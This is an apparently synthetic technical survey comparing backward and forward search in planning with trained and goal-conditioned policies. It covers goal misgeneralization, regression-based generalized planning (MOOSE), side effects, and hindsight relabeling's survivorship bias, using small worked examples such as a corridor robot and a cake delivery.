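# Backward-Chaining Planners, Forward-Simulating Policies and Goal Generalization

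## Searching from the goal, acting from the present, and generalizing a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes and avoid others. A planner searches over sequences of actions before it acts, either backward from the goal or forward from the present situation. A policy, in the sense used here, does no explicit search and returns the response that training has fixed for each situation. Many agents also learn what to aim at from a limited set of training situations. Outside those situations, they sometimes competently pursue a goal their designers never intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. It is an open question whether the way an agent searches affects which goal it pursues in unfamiliar situations. The question is difficult partly because people use "backward" and "forward" for several properties of an agent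 that can vary independently.

### A robot in a corridor

A corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a shut door at each end and a room behind each door. A robot stands on square 3, and its charger is in the right-hand room. A state fully describes the situation at one moment by specifying where the robot is, which doors are open and which room holds the charger. The robot has three actions, left, right and open. The last opens the nearby door and works only on squares 1 and 5. The goal is a condition on states, namely that the robot is in the room with the charger. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) uses a similar problem, in which a person must get the keys, open the door and leave the house. It defines a plan as a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it occurs, that leads from the initial state to one satisfying the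 goal. The robot's shortest plan is right, right, open, right.

The task can also be stated in terms of reward, a number the environment gives the robot after each action. Suppose the robot gets 1 for entering the charger's room and 0 for everything else. Its return is the sum of these rewards with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the four-step plan has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73. Adding a step left and a step back lowers the return to 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so maximizing return selects the shortest route. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, treat classical planning as a special case of such reward problems, in which actions have certain effects, goal states replace a general reward function, and the initial state is known.

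Backward search begins with the goal "robot in the right-hand room". The useful last action is a step right from square 5 with the door open, so "on square 5, right door open" becomes a subgoal. Opening the door achieves that subgoal from "on square 5". The robot can reach square 5 by stepping right from square 4, and square 4 by stepping right from square 3, where it already is. The search stops there, and the actions it found, in reverse order, form the plan. *Duality in STRIPS planning* (Suda, 2013) points out that each subgoal stands for a set of states. For example, "on square 5" holds whether the left door is open or shut. Opening the left door never enters the search because it contributes to none of the subgoals.

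Forward search needs a world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. From square 3, the model predicts square 2 for left and square 4 for right, and the search continues from both. After three steps, the search has generated six new states, not counting repeats, and half of them are on the way to the wrong room. At the fourth step, one branch enters the right-hand room, the goal test succeeds, and the search returns the same plan as before. A chain of states like this, produced by applying one action after another, is called a rollout. Boutilier and colleagues note that forward search does not use the goal to decide where to look, while backward search does not use the starting state.

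In larger problems, the search needs some guidance. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, searches forward through a tree of moves, using the rules of the game as its world model. A neural network guides the search by suggesting moves and estimating how good each position is. Its successor MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), uses a learned model in its search instead of the rules.

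The third way to get the robot into the room is a trained policy. Under this policy, the robot goes right on squares 3 and 4. On square 5, it opens the door if the door is shut and goes right if the door is open. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error on reward, can produce such a policy by making actions that lead to reward more likely. In *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) distinguish planning, which uses a model and stores only a temporary solution for the states at hand, from reinforcement learning, which stores a lasting solution for all states. They classify AlphaZero, which does both, as model-based reinforcement learning.

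### Three properties that often run together

All three methods take the robot to the charger, but only the two searches represent the goal as an explicit condition that one could read or change. The trained policy contains a rule for acting, and if the charger was always on the right during training, that rule need not refer to a charger at all. Whether the goal is an explicit input or is learned from reward is therefore a separate matter from the direction of search. For example, a goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as an input alongside the current state but does no explicit search. Moerland and colleagues also separate the two, listing goal-conditioning among the forms a solution can take and forward or backward sampling among the ways to choose which state to work on next.

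An agent can learn about one goal from data collected while it pursued another. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses "commanding" a goal to mean having the agent act toward it. Suppose the trainer commands the right-hand room and the robot enters the left-hand one. Training can count the episode as a failed attempt at the right-hand room. It can also use hindsight relabeling, which treats the episode as if the left-hand room had been the goal. Matthews and colleagues go further and update the agent on every goal in a finite set at once, so the update does not use the commanded goal.

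| Agent | Search when choosing an action | Where the goal is | Goals in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression planner | Backward | Explicit input | No training |
| Progression planner | Forward | Explicit input | No training |
| Tree search with learned values, as in AlphaZero | Forward | Largely absorbed from game results | One fixed objective |
| Goal-conditioned policy with hindsight relabeling | None | Explicit input | Commanded, and assigned afterwards |
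| Ordinary reinforcement-learning policy | None | Absorbed from reward | One fixed objective |

(Regression and progression are the planning literature's names for backward and forward search.)

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that relabels stored episodes by changing the goal attached to them. Despite the method's name, the resulting policy acts forward. It takes the present state and a goal and outputs the next action, with no search from the goal at any stage. The method also keeps the original goal in the data, so the policy learns from both commanded and reassigned goals. Many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms also work backward during training, passing value from a rewarded state to the states that came before it, but the policy they produce still acts from the present state.

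"None" in the table's second column describes the procedure around the network and may not describe what the network does internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained without an explicit model to push boxes onto targets appears to search internally both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

Regression and progression planners differ only in search direction, but neither learns a goal, so comparing them can't show how direction affects goal generalization. Tree search and an ordinary policy can share an objective and a training history, but comparing them tests only the effect of having search at all. No published experiment seems to have trained two agents that differed only in search direction and then measured which goal each pursued in new situations.

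### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

If we train the robot only in corridors with the charger on the right and test it in corridors with the charger on the left, it faces a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those it meets later. The robot may go left to the charger, as intended. It may competently walk right, open the door and enter the empty room, which is goal misgeneralization. Or it may wander about or get stuck at a door, which is a capability failure, meaning incompetent behavior that achieves no coherent goal.

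Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made the distinction formal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which defines goal misgeneralization by two conditions. Reward in the new environment is low, and the agent's path is better explained as the pursuit of some objective than as the output of a fixed rule with no objective. To check the second condition, they compare two probabilities for the observed path τ. The first averages over possible reward functions R, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R)η(R), where η(R) is the prior weight on each. The second averages over fixed rules in the same way. They tested this on a small grid in which any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that walked to the goal's old location and one that found the goal wherever it was were both classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved scored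 about 0.07. The comparison therefore identifies capability failure, but the reward is needed to distinguish a wrong goal from the right one. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the test setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. The two definitions can classify the same behavior differently. If training never taught the robot to walk left, its trip to the right-hand room is still goal-directed and still earns no reward, so Langosco and colleagues would count it as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' definition seems better for comparing planners with policies, because a difference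 in skill could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in goals. With a goal-conditioned policy, capability is easy to check by commanding the robot to go to the left-hand room and seeing whether it gets there.

Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally. Both apply only when the training reward was correct, which separates goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward its designers wrote.

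An experiment to find out which goal a robot has learned needs test situations in which pursuing each candidate goal leads to different behaviour. A proxy goal, such as "enter the right-hand room", earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a layout non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Corridors with the charger on the right are non-distinguishing, so success in them doesn't show which goal the robot has learned. Corridors with the charger on the left are distinguishing, because a policy can be perfect by the proxy there and earn no true reward. High true return on ordinary layouts, together with low true return and high proxy return on distinguishing ones, would suggest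 that the robot has learned the proxy. A capability failure would produce low return on both goals.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but leave low reward undefined. One way to measure how low a reward is would be regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues use. Regret is the best return any policy could get in a layout minus the return this policy got. A robot that enters the wrong room when the charger is on the left has a regret of 0.73, because it earned 0 when the best possible return was 0.73. If both doors are jammed, every robot earns 0, so the regret is also 0.

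Even a clean result leaves some doubt about which proxy the agent has learned. An agent that had learned "enter the right-hand room" would take the same path down this corridor as one that had learned "keep moving right", so only a test in a differently shaped corridor could distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues had to run extra tests for this reason in CoinRun, a simple platform game.

When a planner proposes a target state and then steers toward it, experimenters should also record the proposed targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maps the two kinds of failure onto the validity of the targets and the agent's competence in reaching them. Such a planner can propose an infeasible target, one that the agent cannot reach from where it is, and judging feasibility depends on knowing what the agent can do. An experimenter who records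 only where the agent ended up could easily mistake a bad target for a wrong final goal.

A planner that is given its goal is a simple case. Whether it searches forward from the present or backward from the goal, it will go left if the goal is "in the charger's room" and right if the goal is "in the right-hand room". The case is harder when an agent learns the goal, the world model or the proposed targets from the same narrow experience.

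### What each kind of evidence can answer

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict an agent's behavior in environments it has never seen from how it was trained. Its experiments cover more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments. Whether an agent searches backward from the goal or forward from the present might also help predict its behavior.

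Proofs from classical planning can show whether backward and forward search solve the same problems when the goal is fixed and the model is correct. For policies trained to reach many goals, proofs can show when relabeled data does and does not lead to the right behavior, under each theorem's assumptions.

Training experiments can show which goal an agent pursues after a shift. Some use policies trained toward a single objective, some use agents that receive their goal as an input, and others use planners with learned models, where errors in the model or in the proposed targets also matter. Behavior alone doesn't settle whether an agent with no explicit search has learned to search anyway, or whether it searches from the goal or from the present, so researchers also inspect the network's internals. They can ask a language model for one plan worked out from the goal and another worked out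 from the start, then compare the two. They can also follow a language-model agent through a long task and check whether it keeps to the goal it was given.

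## Proofs and benchmarks from classical planning

Backward and forward search are easiest to compare in classical planning, where a person writes down the goal and the effects of every action before either search begins. The usual notation comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which planned the movements of a robot named Shakey. Aiello and Georgievski date STRIPS to 1971. A STRIPS state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must hold before it can run, add effects add(a), which it makes true, and delete effects del(a), which it makes false. Running a in state s produces the state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), which is s with the delete effects removed and then the add effects included. A goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them satisfies it.

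### The regression rule

Backward search has to work out what must hold before an action so that a set of facts g holds after it. The rule is

regr(g, a) = (g − add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

Regressing a goal g through an action removes from g the facts that the action supplies and adds the facts that the action requires. *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* (Rintanen, 2008) describes regression as computing the weakest precondition, the least that a state must satisfy to guarantee that g holds after the action.

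*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule only if the action adds at least one fact in g and deletes none (add(a) ∩ g ≠ ∅ and del(a) ∩ g = ∅). The ban on deletions is necessary for correctness, because an action that deletes part of g cannot be the one that completes it. Suda explains that the requirement to add a fact affects only efficiency. An action that adds nothing in g leaves a subgoal at least as demanding as g, so the search can safely skip it.

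Skipping such actions can save a lot of work. Aiello and Georgievski describe a logistics problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, which has 45 million possible loading actions. Only 180,000 of them involve a given container.

### Bringing the cake in

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with an example in which a robot and a dog are in a kitchen and a cake is in the backyard. The goal is a single fact, that the cake is in the kitchen. The robot can move between the two places, which deletes the fact that it is in the old one. It can pick up an object if it is in the same place and its hand is free, which deletes the facts that the object is there and that the hand is free. Putting the object down frees the hand and gives the object a new location.

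The shortest plan has four actions: move to the backyard, pick up the cake, move to the kitchen, and put down the cake. Regression goes through them from the last to the first.

| Action | Takes out | Puts in | Must hold before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put down cake in kitchen | Cake in kitchen | Robot in kitchen, robot holding cake | Robot in kitchen, robot holding cake |
| Move from backyard to kitchen | Robot in kitchen | Robot in backyard | Robot in backyard, robot holding cake |
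| Pick up cake in backyard | Robot holding cake | Robot in backyard, cake in backyard, hand free | Robot in backyard, cake in backyard, hand free |
| Move from kitchen to backyard | Robot in backyard | Robot in kitchen | Robot in kitchen, cake in backyard, hand free |

The initial state contains all three facts in the last row, so the search ends. The initial state also includes the fact that the dog is in the kitchen, but this fact never enters the conditions because none of the four actions requires or supplies it. The same plan would work with the dog in the backyard. A forward search starts from the full description of the kitchen, including the dog, and picking up the dog is one of the first actions it has to evaluate.

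The dog does appear in the conditions if the plan involves it. Suppose the robot carries the dog out, puts it down in the backyard and then fetches the cake. Regressing this six-action plan gives the same conditions as before until the search needs an action that frees the robot's hand. Putting down the dog does this, so "robot holding dog" replaces the free-hand condition. Two actions earlier, "dog in kitchen" is added, and the initial state still satisfies all the conditions. Backward search therefore accepts this plan too, although it is longer and leaves the dog outside.

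### Why both directions accept the same plans

A state satisfies the regressed goal exactly when the action can run there and its result satisfies g. This holds for the regression rule that does not require the action to add a fact in g, as long as no action both adds and deletes the same fact. Applying the argument to each action, from last to first, extends it to the whole plan. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) states as a theorem that a sequence of actions is a plan if and only if the initial state satisfies the goal regressed through the entire sequence. Forward search runs the sequence from the initial state and checks the goal at the end, so a sequence passes this test exactly when it passes the regression test.

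Backward search requires each action to add something the goal needs, so it excludes plans with superfluous steps. For example, the robot could deliver the cake to the kitchen and then pick up the dog. This plan achieves the goal, but backward search never generates it because picking up the dog supplies nothing the goal needs. Removing such a step always leaves a shorter plan that works, so the requirement never rules out every solution to a solvable problem. Aiello and Georgievski accordingly describe both algorithms as sound, meaning that any plan they return is a solution, and complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists.

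Suda proved that backward search on a STRIPS problem carries out exactly the same steps as forward search on a converted version of the problem. The conversion replaces the initial state with every fact that is not in the goal, replaces the goal with every fact that is not in the initial state, and swaps each action's preconditions with its delete effects. A forward planner can therefore be turned into a backward one by converting its input. The proof requires goals and preconditions to be plain lists of facts, so it does not carry over directly to planning languages that allow negated facts.

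In this setting, the direction of search does not by itself change the goal, since both searches return only sequences that achieve it in the model. The theorem holds for every initial state the model can describe, so a distribution shift in the starting situation doesn't make their goals differ. The two searches may still return different plans for the same problem, because they start from different places and may break ties differently. With limited time, one may find a plan where the other runs out of time, but that is a capability failure and the goal is the same.

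### Speed and impossible states

Suda's conversion also lets the same planner run forward and, in effect, backward. Suda converted 1,564 problems from the International Planning Competition and gave each planner three minutes per problem. FF, a forward planner guided by estimates of the distance to the goal, solved 1,009 of the originals and 136 of the converted versions. LAMA, which won a track of the 2011 competition, solved 1,192 originals and 175 converted versions. After several changes to suit the converted problems, FF solved 695 of them. The backward version did better than ordinary FF in a few domains, solving 44 of 50 woodworking problems to ordinary FF's 18. Suda attributes the differences to asymmetries in the benchmark problems and finds nothing inherent in either direction that would explain them.

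Backward search can be slow partly because it generates descriptions of situations that could never occur. In the cake example, the robot needs to be in the backyard with the cake and have a free hand just before picking the cake up. Putting the cake down in the kitchen would free the robot's hand, and both of Chen and colleagues' conditions allow this step. Regressing through that step produces a subgoal in which the robot is in both the kitchen and the backyard, and the cake is both in the backyard and in the robot's hand. The action definitions don't specify that a robot can be in only one place.

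*Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (2022) uses the term "spurious states" for descriptions like this, which backward search can reach but forward search cannot. Exploring them wastes time, but they cannot appear in a finished plan, because if a chain of subgoals connected an impossible state to the initial state, running the actions forward would produce the impossible state. This protection depends on an exact model, so a planner with a learned subgoal generator may lack it.

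Planners can discard many impossible states early by finding mutexes, pairs of facts that cannot both be true. In Suda's tests, a check of this kind gave FF its biggest gain, raising its score on the converted problems from 204 to 682. *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Spurious Transitions on Abstraction-based Heuristics* (2017) cites similar findings for symbolic search, which handles sets of states at once as logical formulas. With mutexes from a standard algorithm, forward and backward symbolic search performed about equally well.

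Most planning researchers nevertheless chose forward search. In *Revisiting Regression in Planning* (2013), Alcázar, Borrajo and colleagues report that the field had largely abandoned backward search over the previous decade. Aiello and Georgievski say the main reason is that backward search deals with sets of states, which makes it harder to design good estimates of the remaining distance. So researchers preferred forward planners for their speed, which is not evidence that these planners retain their goals better.

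### Turning plans into general rules

A planner that solves each problem from scratch learns nothing that could generalize to other problems. Generalized planning instead aims to find one program that solves a whole family of related problems, including ones larger than any in training. Chen and colleagues built MOOSE, a generalized planner that learns such programs by regression.

For each training problem, MOOSE orders the facts in the goal and finds a shortest plan for each fact in turn, starting from where the previous plan ended. By default it tries up to three orders. It then regresses each fact through its plan and records a rule at every step. Each rule contains the conditions that must hold, the fact to be achieved and the actions that remain. Finally, MOOSE replaces the names of specific objects with variables, which is called lifting.

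The cake plan produces four rules. If the robot is holding an object at the object's goal location, the shortest rule is to put it down. If the robot is holding the object somewhere else, the next rule is to move to the goal location and then put it down. To solve a new problem, MOOSE searches for a rule whose conditions hold and whose goal matches a fact not yet achieved, preferring rules with fewer actions left. It carries out the rule's actions and repeats the search until it has achieved the whole goal, no rule applies or it detects a cycle.

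Unlike the corridor robot's trained policy, a MOOSE rule refers to the goal explicitly and applies only when the current problem's goal includes the fact that the rule achieves. Training on deliveries to the kitchen gives a rule for deliveries anywhere, because lifting replaces the kitchen with a variable. Regression also keeps coincidences in the training set out of the rules. If the dog were in the kitchen in every training problem, a learner that relied on correlations might make the dog's presence a condition for acting. Regression omits this condition because the plan does not depend on it.

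These advantages do not come from backward search. MOOSE gets its training plans from Fast Downward, a planner that searches forward, and then regresses them. It solves new problems by applying its rules forward from the current state. MOOSE uses regression to work out why a plan worked, and any planner with a model of its actions could do the same with a plan it had found another way.

### What the MOOSE theorem assumes

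Chen and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions about the problems, some training set lets MOOSE learn rules that are sound and complete for every test problem. The first assumption is that the facts in the goal are independent, meaning that planning for them one at a time, in any order and by any shortest plan, always achieves the whole goal. The second is that the plan for each fact is no longer than some fixed bound. This bound leaves only finitely many kinds of plan, up to a renaming of objects, so a large enough training set can include them all.

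A "large enough" training set may be very large, because the proof's bound on the number of training problems grows exponentially. For the cake domain, with its three kinds of action and plans of at most four steps, the bound is about 130 billion problems. That is a worst case, and a single delivery was enough to produce the four rules above, but the theorem gives no guarantee for smaller training sets.

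Guaranteeing that the rules lead to shortest plans requires a further assumption, that the goal facts can be ordered so that their separate plans add up to a shortest plan for the whole goal. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with two facts that each take two steps to achieve. Achieving one after the other takes four steps, but a plan that is slightly roundabout for one of them achieves both in three.

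Regression can also be used to check a proposed general solution. Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, note that an earlier method for learning simplified models from sample problems guarantees their soundness only on those samples. They use regression to reduce soundness over the whole family of problems to logical conditions that a theorem prover can check. Their system verified the simplified models in all seven domains they tried, in seconds. In one family, the solution is to keep moving the top block of a tower to the table until block A is clear, and a proof covers towers of any height, not just those tested.

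### How MOOSE performed

Chen and colleagues tested MOOSE on 720 problems from eight domains, with half an hour for each problem. MOOSE solved 719.6 on average over five training runs, while LAMA solved 558. An earlier system that learns sketches (ways of splitting a problem into easier parts) solved 282.6 in its best setting. Many of the test problems were far larger than the training problems. In Gripper, where a robot moves balls, the training problems had at most five balls and the test problems had up to 48,500.

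This is strong evidence that the rules still work when problem size changes. It is weaker evidence about how regression compares with forward search, because MOOSE was trained on each domain beforehand, for between 9 seconds and about 9 minutes on average, while LAMA had no training. Chen and colleagues also chose domains in which finding some plan is easy but finding the shortest is hard, and they removed route-finding from two of them.

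In a second, cleaner comparison, MOOSE's rules limited the actions that SymK, an existing planner, could consider while looking for shortest plans. SymK solved an average of 182.8 of 240 problems optimally with the rules, compared with 154 without them. Scorpion, the best single planner in the optimal track of the 2023 competition, solved 140. The rules came from limited training data and could in principle have excluded every shortest plan, but every plan found was optimal.

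### Goals that interfere with each other

To see how often goals are independent, Chen and colleagues took problems from 38 competition domains, put the goal facts in a random order and had a planner achieve them one at a time. Of the 1,184 outputs, 590 were valid plans for the whole goal. Every output was valid in 13 domains, including all 150 for Miconic, an elevator domain. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, none of the 35 was valid.

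Gerald Sussman described the classic case of interference in 1973. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the planner tries to get A on B first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. If it tries to get B on C first, it builds a tower with A at the bottom and has to dismantle it to get at A. The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C and then put A on B, an order that doesn't follow from either part of the goal alone.

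A planner that makes a single pass through the two facts ends with only one of them achieved. It has the right goal but splits it up badly, so an observer might mistake it for an agent whose goal was only to put one block on another, a proxy for the full goal. A search for both facts together finds the three-move solution, whether it runs forward or backward.

MOOSE can succeed even when goals are not independent. In Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, only 16 of 39 outputs were valid when the planner took the goals one at a time, but MOOSE solved all 90 test problems. This may be because MOOSE keeps applying rules until every fact in the goal holds, so it can restore one that a later step has undone. Chen and colleagues also tried regressing two or three facts together. In Gripper, regressing two at a time shortened plans by 25 percent. However, regressing facts together produced many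 more rules. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, the number rose from 88 to 2,450.

### Meeting the goal and leaving the dog outside

The six-action cake plan achieves the goal, but it also moves the dog from the kitchen to the backyard. Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change a plan causes that is not explicitly part of the goal. By their count for STRIPS, the four-action plan has one unavoidable side effect, that the cake is no longer in the backyard, and the six-action plan has three. A search for the shortest plan would leave the dog in the kitchen, but only because moving it takes extra steps.

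The harmful plan is often the shortest one. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot truck that has to reach a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses, which makes those squares unusable for animals. If it drives straight there, it cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean at most three squares, but if it chooses them well, two of the three destinations stay within reach. Forward and backward search both accept the direct route because it gets the truck to the factory.

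Regression ignores facts that have no bearing on the goal. This kept the dog out of the cake rules, but it also means regression can miss harm. An action's delete effects matter to the rule only if they remove something in the current subgoal. Forward search computes the full final state, including the oil, but its goal test doesn't check for it.

Klassen and colleagues tried several remedies on 12 problems from four domains. Minimizing the number of changed facts did little to help the animals. It cut the changes in the truck problem from 17 to 13 but left all three destinations blocked. In one floor-painting problem, a plan with fewer changes blocked another agent's goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Listing the goals that other agents might have and penalizing plans that made those goals unreachable worked better. This reduced the blocked destinations from three to one, though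 planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

One version of the method safeguards another agent's goal by regressing it through that agent's plan and checking whether the final state still satisfies one of the resulting conditions. If it does, the other agent can still reach its goal by following the plan from the appropriate step.

A designer who knows which harm to rule out can state it directly. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planning problems with a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. For the robot, that condition could be "dog in backyard". This requires that someone has thought of the dog and that the model tracks where it is.

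These harms result from an incomplete goal that the planner achieved as written, so they are not cases of goal misgeneralization. The distinction matters when testing learned agents, because an agent that harms something its designers care about may have learned the wrong goal or may be correctly pursuing an incomplete one.

### From written goals to learned ones

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), point out that people have often developed a planning problem's model and goal together, so the goal mentions exactly those parts of the modeled world that should change. Standard benchmarks likewise assume complete goals. With a model learned from data, the person setting the goal may not know which facts the model contains, or how small an object must be to count as small in it. Someone who gives instructions in ordinary language may also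 expect the planner to fill in what any person would take for granted. A rich learned model could help in one respect, since it may represent side effects that a hand-written model leaves out.

Forward and backward search are guaranteed to be equivalent only when they use the same goal and model, and a learned agent could have either one wrong. Both searches would pursue a wrongly learned goal, but direction might affect the agent earlier, during learning. An agent could learn one model to predict the next state and another to propose the previous one. If these models were inconsistent, the theorem would no longer guarantee that both searches accept the same plans. Or a policy might learn by imitating a planner's solutions, and forward and backward planners that tend to find different plans would give it different training examples. Planning benchmarks can't show whether either effect is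 large enough to change which goal an agent learns.

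## Proofs about policies trained to reach many goals

A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input, as a planner does, but it must learn from experience how to reach the goal. Some of that experience usually comes from hindsight relabeling. Proofs can establish when relabeling leads to the right behavior and when it doesn't. Other proofs show how much information about its environment a policy must contain if it can reach many goals, which helps determine how much such a policy differs from a planner.

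### Relabeling step by step

Andrychowicz and colleagues motivated Hindsight Experience Replay with a bit-flipping task. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one of them. Each episode lasts n steps and has a random starting row and target row. The reward is 0 when the row matches the target and −1 otherwise. With more than about 40 bits, an untrained agent will practically never reach the target, so every reward is −1 and standard reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from.

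For example, an agent might start with a row of four bits at 0000 and have 1111 as its goal. If it flips bit 1, bit 2, bit 1 again and then bit 3, the row passes through 1000, 1100 and 0100 and ends at 0110, and all four rewards are −1. The algorithm stores these four transitions with the original goal. It also stores a second copy with 0110 as the goal and recomputed rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, where the 0 marks a success.

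The algorithm then learns from both copies. In Q-learning, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a, g) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, when the goal is g. For each stored transition from s to s′ with reward r, it moves this estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g),

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. The update is off-policy, meaning that the data can come from an agent that was behaving differently from the policy being learned. In the example, the agent chose its flips with 1111 as its input. That affected which bits it flipped, but it had no effect on what a flip does to the row.

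The update uses the value of the best next action, so it can give a low value to an action the agent took. If the goal is 0110, the first flip of bit 1 was wasted. With γ = 0.98, the correct value is −1 for starting with bit 2 and about −2.94 for starting with bit 1. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, a simpler method, skips the value estimates and trains the policy to copy the recorded actions under the new goal, including the wasted flip. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies a related weakness in this method: it never uses a failure to reach the original goal as evidence that the actions were unsuitable for that goal.

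Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard deep Q-learning algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, using an algorithm that solved none of these tasks without relabeling. Relabeling worked best when the new goals came from later states in the same episode, with four or eight relabeled copies for each original.

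The method needs a map m from states to goals such that every state s achieves the goal m(s). In the bit-flipping task, m returns the state itself. For the robot arm, it returns the object's position and ignores the arm. A person writes this map and thereby decides which features of an outcome count as the goal.

### Why relabeling is sound when actions have certain effects

An update rule is unbiased if it moves the estimates in the right direction on average. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proved that relabeling is unbiased in deterministic environments, where a state and an action fully determine the next state. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other and has some chance of trying every action, whatever its state and goal. Under these conditions, the average update is zero once the estimates are correct. If there are finitely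 many states, only the correct estimates have this property.

The proof depends on how relabeling picks goals. Given a transition from s to s′, relabeling picks a goal from what happened afterwards, so the goal carries information about s′. This could make Q-learning updates incorrect, because they require each s′ to appear in the data as often as the action produces it. In a deterministic environment, the state and action already determine s′, so knowing the goal cannot change its probability. Relabeling then affects only how often each combination of state, action and goal appears in training.

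The theorem is about the average update. It does not cover how quickly the estimates become correct, or how a neural network behaves when given goals missing from its training data. Finding out whether policies generalize to more distant goals, for example, requires experiments.

Blier and Ollivier also proved that relabeling can fail when outcomes depend on chance. They took an arbitrary finite environment and added an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, relabeling treats the action as a good way of getting to that state. They proved that the learner overestimates the action's value for every goal and from every state where the agent is not yet frozen. In a test with four-dimensional positions, the learner with relabeling always chose the freezing action, while Q-learning without relabeling learned the task.

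### A gamble that looks better than it is

A small calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a robot can jump down a chute that has a 10 percent chance of dropping it at its goal and otherwise drops it somewhere else. It stays where it lands until the episode ends. The robot tries the chute 100 times with the same goal, succeeding 10 times and failing 90 times. From these records alone, the learner would correctly estimate the chance of success at 10 percent.

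Relabeling now adds four copies of each attempt, with goals taken from where the robot was afterwards. The robot was at its goal after the 10 lucky jumps, so their copies add 40 successes. It was somewhere else after the 90 unlucky jumps, so their copies have other goals and add no failures for this one. The learner then has 50 successes in 140 records for this goal and estimates the chance of success at about 36 percent.

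Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.8 for each step after the first. The chute takes one step, so its value equals its chance of success, which is 0.10 but which the learner estimates as 0.36. If another route takes six steps and always works, it is worth 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The learner therefore prefers the chute, even though the other route is worth more than three times as much. More data would not help, because 10,000 attempts would give 5,000 successes in 14,000 records, which is still about 0.36.

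In general, if the true chance is p and each attempt has k relabeled copies, the estimate is p(1 + k)/(1 + kp). This equals p when p is 0 or 1, which is consistent with the theorem for deterministic environments, and is too high for any p in between. With three copies, the learner would estimate 31 percent and keep to the safe route. With eight copies, the estimate would be 50 percent.

In *USHER*, Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022) call the error survivorship bias. They demonstrated it on a grid where the direct path to the goal crosses a square with a 75 percent chance of stopping the robot. The learner with relabeling took the direct path, while ordinary Q-learning took a longer, safe one. In another test, a simulated car trained with relabeling ran a red light.

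### Correcting the odds

Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by importance sampling, which gives less weight to records that turn up too often and more to those that turn up too rarely. They keep the goal the policy was given separate from the goal used to compute the reward, and they relabel only the second. They then prove that relabeling inflates the frequency of an outcome s′ by the ratio

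f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a).

The denominator is the probability before the outcome that relabeling will pick g as the goal. The numerator is the same probability once the outcome is known. The full formula also accounts for the policy's own goal and the number of steps left. For the chute, the probability is 0.1 before the jump and 1 after a lucky landing, so successes are ten times too common among the relabeled records.

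Dividing by this ratio does not repair the estimate on its own. After an unlucky landing the ratio is zero, and the relabeled records contain no failures to which one could give more weight. Schramm and colleagues therefore mix in goals chosen without regard to the outcome. If these make up a share α of the records, the weight for each record is

W = f(g | s, a) / [α f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g | s′)].

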